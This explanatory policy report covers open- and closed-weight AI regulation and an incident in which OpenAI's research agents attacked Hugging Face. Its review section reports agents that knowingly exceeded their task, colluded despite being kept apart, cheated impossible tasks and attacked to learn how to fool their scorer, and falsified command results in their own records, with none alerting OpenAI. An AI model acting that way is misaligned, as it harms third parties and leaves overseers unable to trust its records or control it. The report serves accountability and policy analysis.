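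Security chiefs who discussed the case at a meeting on 23 July recommended having both open-weight and closed models. Nearly 700 of them attended, and a briefing from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, summarised their conclusions. It advised companies to keep a tested open-weight model in reserve and to seek access to capable commercial models. A closed model might be better at the difficult parts of an investigation, but the open-weight one would still work if the closed model's provider blocked the company's account. The briefing also suggested rehearsing what to do if a model refuses to help.

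### A danger that exists before release

A closed developer's monitoring and bans apply to its customers. They could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself was the user and had deliberately turned off the protections.

OpenAI had a good reason to do so, because such tests help it decide which safeguards a public version needs. But it could have monitored the agents more closely without blocking anything. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that an automated review system used with its public products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI made these measurements afterwards and on its own models, so they support monitoring internal tests but don't prove that the same system would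 have prevented everything.

Public inspection could not have caught the danger either, because outsiders cannot test a model they do not know exists. OpenAI never planned to sell or publish the research model. Keeping a model private is normally the most cautious choice a developer can make, but in this case it did not protect Hugging Face.

The same thing could happen to the developer of an open-weight model. Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, it too was testing a strong hacking model on its own servers. If the model had escaped, the plan to publish its weights later would have made no difference. So the incident does not show that open development is inherently safer than closed development. The risk depends on how capable the model is and how carefully its developer contains it, and in 2026 the most capable models belonged mostly to closed developers.

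OpenAI was at least able to stop its model once it understood the problem. It began shutting down the tests on 19 July, had locked away most copies of the weights by 23 July, and ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It also had records of what the agents had done and why. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon. Anyone with enough computing power could then run a similar experiment with poorer isolation and no monitoring, and might not admit it if something went wrong.

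After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reported that its own models had also got out of test environments and gained access to other systems on three occasions, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Without Anthropic's report, outsiders could not have counted these cases. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers doubted better security controls alone would prevent more of them as agents improve.

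### The outside review

OpenAI invited METR and another research non-profit, Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at the company. In their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Their main conclusions were:

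- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.
- Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They quickly worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had got them.
- They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, so that they could fool it.
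- They often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and took part anyway.
- About 7% of the records contained commands whose results an agent had falsified. The examples that the researchers found were small tests of the method.

The third conclusion corrected both companies' initial description of the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The last conclusion matters for developers that rely on such records for monitoring, because the agents could tamper with some of them. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

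The researchers who conducted the review had more access than METR was given for gpt-oss a year earlier. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They needed the models because the records were too long to read, and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered often unreliable. For this work they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They could not query the research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

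The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the matters for which the company was most accountable. The researchers did not assess its safeguards, how far the agents had got into either company's systems, or whether its planned repairs would work, and the warning signs from May fell outside the period they studied. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They acknowledge, with unusual honesty, that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but reviewers who depend on an invitation have a reason to be lenient.

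Others wanted answers that did not depend on OpenAI's consent. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who runs Schneier on Security, asked why nobody was prosecuting the company under American computer crime law. Delangue, whose company had reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the culprit, said he strongly believed OpenAI had acted without malice, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, called the decision to continue testing "reckless" and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over its records. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted scrutiny before another accident.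 He called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

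## How European and American rules treat open and closed models

Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* that European lawmakers had learned about the Hugging Face intrusion from "a corporate blog". On 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's admission, the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers that break the EU AI Act. The United States has no comparable federal law. Its government mostly asks developers to cooperate, but it can also act abruptly, as when it forced Fable 5 offline.

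### What open-source models escape in Europe

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A chess program does not qualify, however much computing its training took.

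The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever puts the model on the EU market under its own name, whether free or paid. When a developer uploads weights to a site such as Hugging Face, the provider is the developer, not the site. When a consortium publishes a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider. If BigScience published BLOOM today, Hugging Face, as the project's coordinator, would probably keep those duties after the project ended.

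According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, all model providers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Unless their models are open-source, they must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, and appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

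The Act uses "open source" more loosely than the Open Source Initiative does. A developer must publish the weights, a description of the model's architecture and information on how to use it, but can withhold the training code, so many open-weight models can qualify. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A research-only licence would fail this test, as would one that requires companies with many users to sign a separate agreement.

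The Commission allows reasonable safety restrictions, so it might accept BLOOM's ban on certain harmful uses. GLM-5.3's licence is harder to classify. Z.ai can describe its security review as a safety measure, but the review applies only to companies with revenue above $10 billion, which resembles the size-based conditions that the Commission rejects.

The exemption rests on the idea that publishing a model already makes it transparent, which is only partly true. A closed developer has to document how it tested the model and what it found, and nobody can read those results from the weights. Outsiders can test an open model themselves, but this may happen months after its release.

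### One model on each side of the threshold

The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that the most advanced models could cause across the EU. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate of this total is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens.

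Suppose that a Canadian university trains a model with 8 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

An American company trains one with 300 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Both publish their weights in Europe under a qualifying licence. The second column below shows the obligations the university would have if it had kept its model closed and sold access.

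| Duty | University's model, open | University's model, closed | Company's model, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for authorities and businesses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Testing for systemic risks and reducing them | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
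| Protecting the model from theft and misuse | No | No | Yes |

The company has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that its model will cross the threshold. It can argue that the model is less capable than expected for the amount of computing used, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

Above the threshold, the law treats open and closed models alike, but some duties suit open weights badly. Protecting the weights from theft matters only until the company publishes them. After that, the company can report only the incidents it hears about. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release. For open-weight models, it puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to users.

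Training compute is also a crude measure of danger. A large model whose developer has filtered out virology counts as a systemic risk, while a smaller one trained specifically for hacking may not. The Commission can designate a smaller model if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the Commission had given lower priority to a rule setting the criteria for such designations. Clear criteria would help most with open-weight models, because developers cannot recall released weights if the designation comes late.

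### Who is responsible after a modification

The Commission treats someone who changes a published model as the provider of the new version, with duties of their own, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, it checks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

A third of the compute used to train the American company's model is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A business that trained the model on another 6 trillion tokens would use about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and become a provider. It would have to notify the Commission and assess the systemic risks of its version, but it would only have to document its changes.

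Fine-tuning the same model on 300 million tokens of biology, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, would take 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 17,000 times less than the one-third threshold. Training a model to stop refusing can take even less, and editing the weights directly may involve hardly any training. The computing test therefore misses the modifications that matter most for misuse. The Commission could still argue that removing a model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only indicative. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation.

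These rules partly settle the case of the criminal who uses a customer-service version of an open model to break into a hospital's computers. The original publisher is a provider and, if its model is above the threshold, should have assessed the risks before release. The company that fine-tuned the model is probably not a provider, and the site that hosted both versions is not one.

But this settles only who had duties under the AI Act, and the guidelines expressly exclude other EU laws, including those on liability. Whether the hospital could recover its losses from anyone would depend on those laws and on what each company could have foreseen. Tse and colleagues consider it an open question who is responsible for harmful modifications.

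### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. OpenAI published gpt-oss three days later, so they applied to it from release. Older models, such as BLOOM and the first version of DeepSeek's R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began in August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million.

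The EU also adopted the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The package delayed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, including some in regulated products, until December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

The European Commission can ask a developer for information and access, require it to reduce a risk, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to start with technical discussions, according to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A recall would work on a closed model, as it did on Fable 5, but the publisher of an open-weight model could withdraw only its own copies.

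The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had only 36 employees when the powers took effect. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. The Next Web wrote that open weights complicate enforcement. They do make it harder to control how people use a model, but they also make testing easier. The AI Office had struggled to get access to Mythos, but it can download GLM-5.3 without asking Z.ai.

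### American policy without a statute

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. The agency thought there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions, but it did not rule them out. It recommended that the government collect and assess evidence, and be ready to act if the risks grew. The agency gave this advice before any open-weight model could complete a simulated attack on a company network.

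President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary system for testing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order covers cyber abilities but not biology.

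The order does not treat open weights differently, and it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval for publishing a model. An open-weight developer could take part and still publish on schedule. Thirty days is longer than the two weeks Z.ai took with GLM-5.3, but a company that doesn't know the classified threshold will have trouble planning a release around it. A Chinese developer is also unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model.

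American officials can test Chinese models without such an arrangement, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but neither developer had to wait for the results.

The government has been stricter with American closed models than the order suggests, as its treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 showed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as effectively the administration's current approach. It also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

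This informal system depends on companies that operate under American jurisdiction and want to stay on good terms with the US government, so it gives officials a lot of influence over Anthropic and OpenAI and very little over Moonshot.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. On 4 December 2026 they stood as follows:

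| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests or audits | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
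| Status | July version in committee, revised outline published 19 November | Introduced | Discussion draft |

Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the earliest version of the FRONTIER Act in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

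The July bill would require developers to publish a report on a model's abilities and risks before or at deployment, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A report published on the day of release is still useful for a closed model, because the developer can respond to criticism by changing the safeguards, but it comes too late for open weights. Similarly, a suspension could stop a company from training its next model but would not affect existing copies of its last one.

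Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which is the right time to review an open-weight model. But the regulator would need to test an altered version of the model, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The regulator could approve closed models more readily, because it could reverse a mistaken approval.

The SAFE AI Act goes further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced it on 19 November. Government evaluators would test models both before developers used them internally and before release. This might have brought in outsiders before OpenAI's research model attacked Hugging Face. The requirement would apply equally to a company that planned to publish its model's weights. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

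The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Suppose a shipping company runs a downloaded model as an agent, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers by mistake. The model's publisher might have to pay, even though it could not monitor or stop the agent. If the shipping company had fine-tuned the model first, a court would have to decide whose model it was. A criminal's deliberate attack is harder to classify as an unintended action, so this liability may cover accidents with open weights better than misuse.

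How strictly any of these laws treated open weights could depend on how it defined deployment. Biometric Update described a 2025 bill that expressly counted open-source release as deployment and would have prohibited it unless the developer complied with a federal testing programme. A law that defined deployment only as offering a service might not cover the publication of weights.

Obernolte said in September that parts of his wider AI package could reach a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and members will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won the midterm elections and will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) found it unclear what form their work on AI would take.

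### Off switches, deadlines and Chinese models

Some narrower bills would affect open and closed models very differently. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

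A developer that gives its weights away will rarely earn that much from them, so the bill would mainly cover closed models, which their operators can already shut down. The bill would still have some value, because operators would have to maintain that ability. But requiring the same of open-weight models would amount to banning them.

The American AI Security Act would make NSA review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review that could be extended by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from endless delays, and it is a reasonable compromise for closed models, because officials could finish their tests after the launch and ask for changes. But releasing open weights is irreversible, and an overworked agency could allow it by missing the deadline.

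The same sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, has proposed the CHINA FIREWALL Act, which would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. This could protect agencies from hidden backdoors and dependence on a foreign supplier, but it would not affect criminals who download the same models.

It would also be awkward to enforce. So many developers build on Alibaba's Qwen models that an agency might have to trace each product's model back through several adaptations. An agency under attack also could not do what Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, unless it had an American open-weight model that was as good and no more likely to refuse its requests.

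### Release in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose replacing the choice between open and closed with several kinds of access:

- Most models would remain available for anyone to download.
- If a model passed a defined danger threshold but was valuable for science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it.
- Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment where they run experiments on the model without receiving the weights.
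- Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these kinds of access.

They say verified access resembles the UK Biobank and dbGaP, which let approved scientists study people's genetic and medical data under security rules. They want government institutes such as AISI to develop the thresholds and tests, because formal international standards take too long to write.

A sandbox keeps control with whoever runs it, but it suits some research better than others. A scientist could fine-tune a model there and measure the effect, but a hospital that needs to keep patient records on its own machines could not use it. Verified downloads are more useful but riskier, because a single leak, like that of Meta's first LLaMA model, would make a restricted model public. The researchers would therefore need security close to the developer's own.

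The European exemption for open-source models gives developers a small reason not to restrict their weights to researchers. The Commission accepts reasonable identity checks in an open-source release, but not a licence limited to research. Below the systemic-risk threshold, a company that shared its weights only with researchers could therefore face more paperwork under EU rules than one that released them to everyone.

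### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues propose a more detailed system. They define "red lines" as outcomes that nobody should accept, such as giving serious help with a biological attack, and "yellow lines" as early signs that a model is getting close to one. To judge a model, a developer considers where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it can do once altered, and how well society could withstand the harm. Because of the last factor, a model that is too dangerous this year could become acceptable later if software makers patched faster or DNA suppliers screened more orders.

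The developer then puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights, because the risk is acceptable even from altered versions |
| Yellow | Restricts access or releases the model in stages, with extra safeguards |
| Red | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

Taking altered versions of a model into account is a strength. Tse and colleagues point out that amateurs don't need to know how to remove safeguards, because a professional team can remove them once and publish the altered model. A developer should therefore judge a model by what the most capable likely attacker could turn it into.

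The yellow zone is less convincing. Restricting access to the weights reduces the risk while the restriction lasts, but a staged release normally ends with publication. The model is then as available as one in the green zone, and the only lasting protection is whatever the developer built into the weights. Staging makes sense if the early stages can lead the developer to stop the release.

The framework also suggests less testing for models well below the best closed ones. A developer could argue that GLM-5.3 qualified for less testing because it was six to seven months behind, although it came close to Mythos Preview on one test of building exploits. A dangerous open model can look more ordinary as closed models improve.

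Tse and colleagues recommend checking whether small increases in risk have added up over successive releases, but they set no numerical limits and leave the final decision to the developer's overall judgement. That judgement would be as hard for outsiders to check as OpenAI's thresholds for gpt-oss were for METR.

### Costs that large companies can carry

Many supporters of open weights fear that rules of this kind would entrench the largest closed developers. If testing, audits and lawyers cost $5 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue spends 10% of it on compliance, while one with $10 billion spends 0.05%. Liability is a further problem for small publishers, which cannot monitor how their models are used and may not be able to insure against what strangers do with them.

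Lawmakers have tried to address this by tying duties to size. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act's requirements are tiered by developer size. The EU exempts open-source models from much of its paperwork and reserves its heaviest duties for models trained with an enormous amount of computing. The Canadian university in the example would have very few duties to the Commission.

Small companies can reasonably be exempted from paperwork but not from rules on dangerous capabilities, since a firm with modest revenue can publish a model that is very good at hacking. It would be better for governments to pay for more of the testing. AISI and CAISI have already tested open-weight models at public expense, and the signatories of the July letter asked the US government to fund evaluation tools. Small developers could then be held to a strict standard without paying for the tests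 themselves.

Even with public money, closed developers would keep their other advantage, which is that they can add filters after a bad test result. But that advantage comes from what each kind of developer can control after release, and a rule that ignored this difference would favour open weights where mistakes last longest.

### Exemptions for releases that nobody can reverse

Critics of open weights object instead that exemptions cover the releases that are hardest to undo. Özcan and colleagues warned that the AI Act could create a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous checks while equally capable open ones receive minimal oversight.

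On paper the Act avoids this, because a model with systemic risk has the same duties whether it is open or closed. Below 10²⁵ FLOP, neither open nor closed developers have to test for systemic risks, and the open-source exemption covers only paperwork. The worry applies better to the threshold, which is the same for open weights that cannot be recalled as for closed models that a company can quickly withdraw. Tse and colleagues' argument for lower thresholds would justify a lower figure for open weights, or at least a quicker way to designate them.

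A lower computing threshold would also cover many harmless models. Computing is easy to measure before training begins, which helps with planning, but testing what an altered model can do would identify dangerous models more accurately. Regulators could combine the two by setting a fairly low computing threshold that only required developers to run such a test.

### Weights published abroad

No European or American rule can recall weights that a Chinese company has published. The AI Act applies to foreign providers that put models on the EU market, and those that want European customers have a reason to comply. But a developer can instead exclude the EU in its licence. If a bank in Frankfurt then built a service on the model, the bank could become the provider and would then owe the Commission a summary of training content it had never seen. A criminal could still download the model and ignore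 the licence.

Strict national rules could leave a country worse off if its developers stopped publishing models and its companies switched to untested foreign ones. Governments therefore have reason to test foreign models too, as American and British officials already do, and not to assume that a ban at home keeps a capability out of reach.

National rules still have some effect. Governments can require hosts within their borders to screen customers or remove a dangerous model, which would make the model harder to find and run. They can also influence what Alibaba and Z.ai release next, because both companies want business customers abroad. Amodei's proposal for global testing would apply more widely, but it needs China's agreement.

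Tse and colleagues report that China's national committee on cybersecurity standards has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about a model's risks and specify prohibited uses. These are recommendations, and bans on particular uses are as hard to enforce in China as anywhere else.

Countries can also prepare for models they don't control. Trump's order of 2 June told officials to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools. If the order works, it would protect them against attackers who use an American closed model, a Chinese open one or no AI at all. But it would have to overcome the shortage of people that left most of the open-source flaws reported by Project Glasswing unpatched. It also offers no comparable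 protection against a biological attack.
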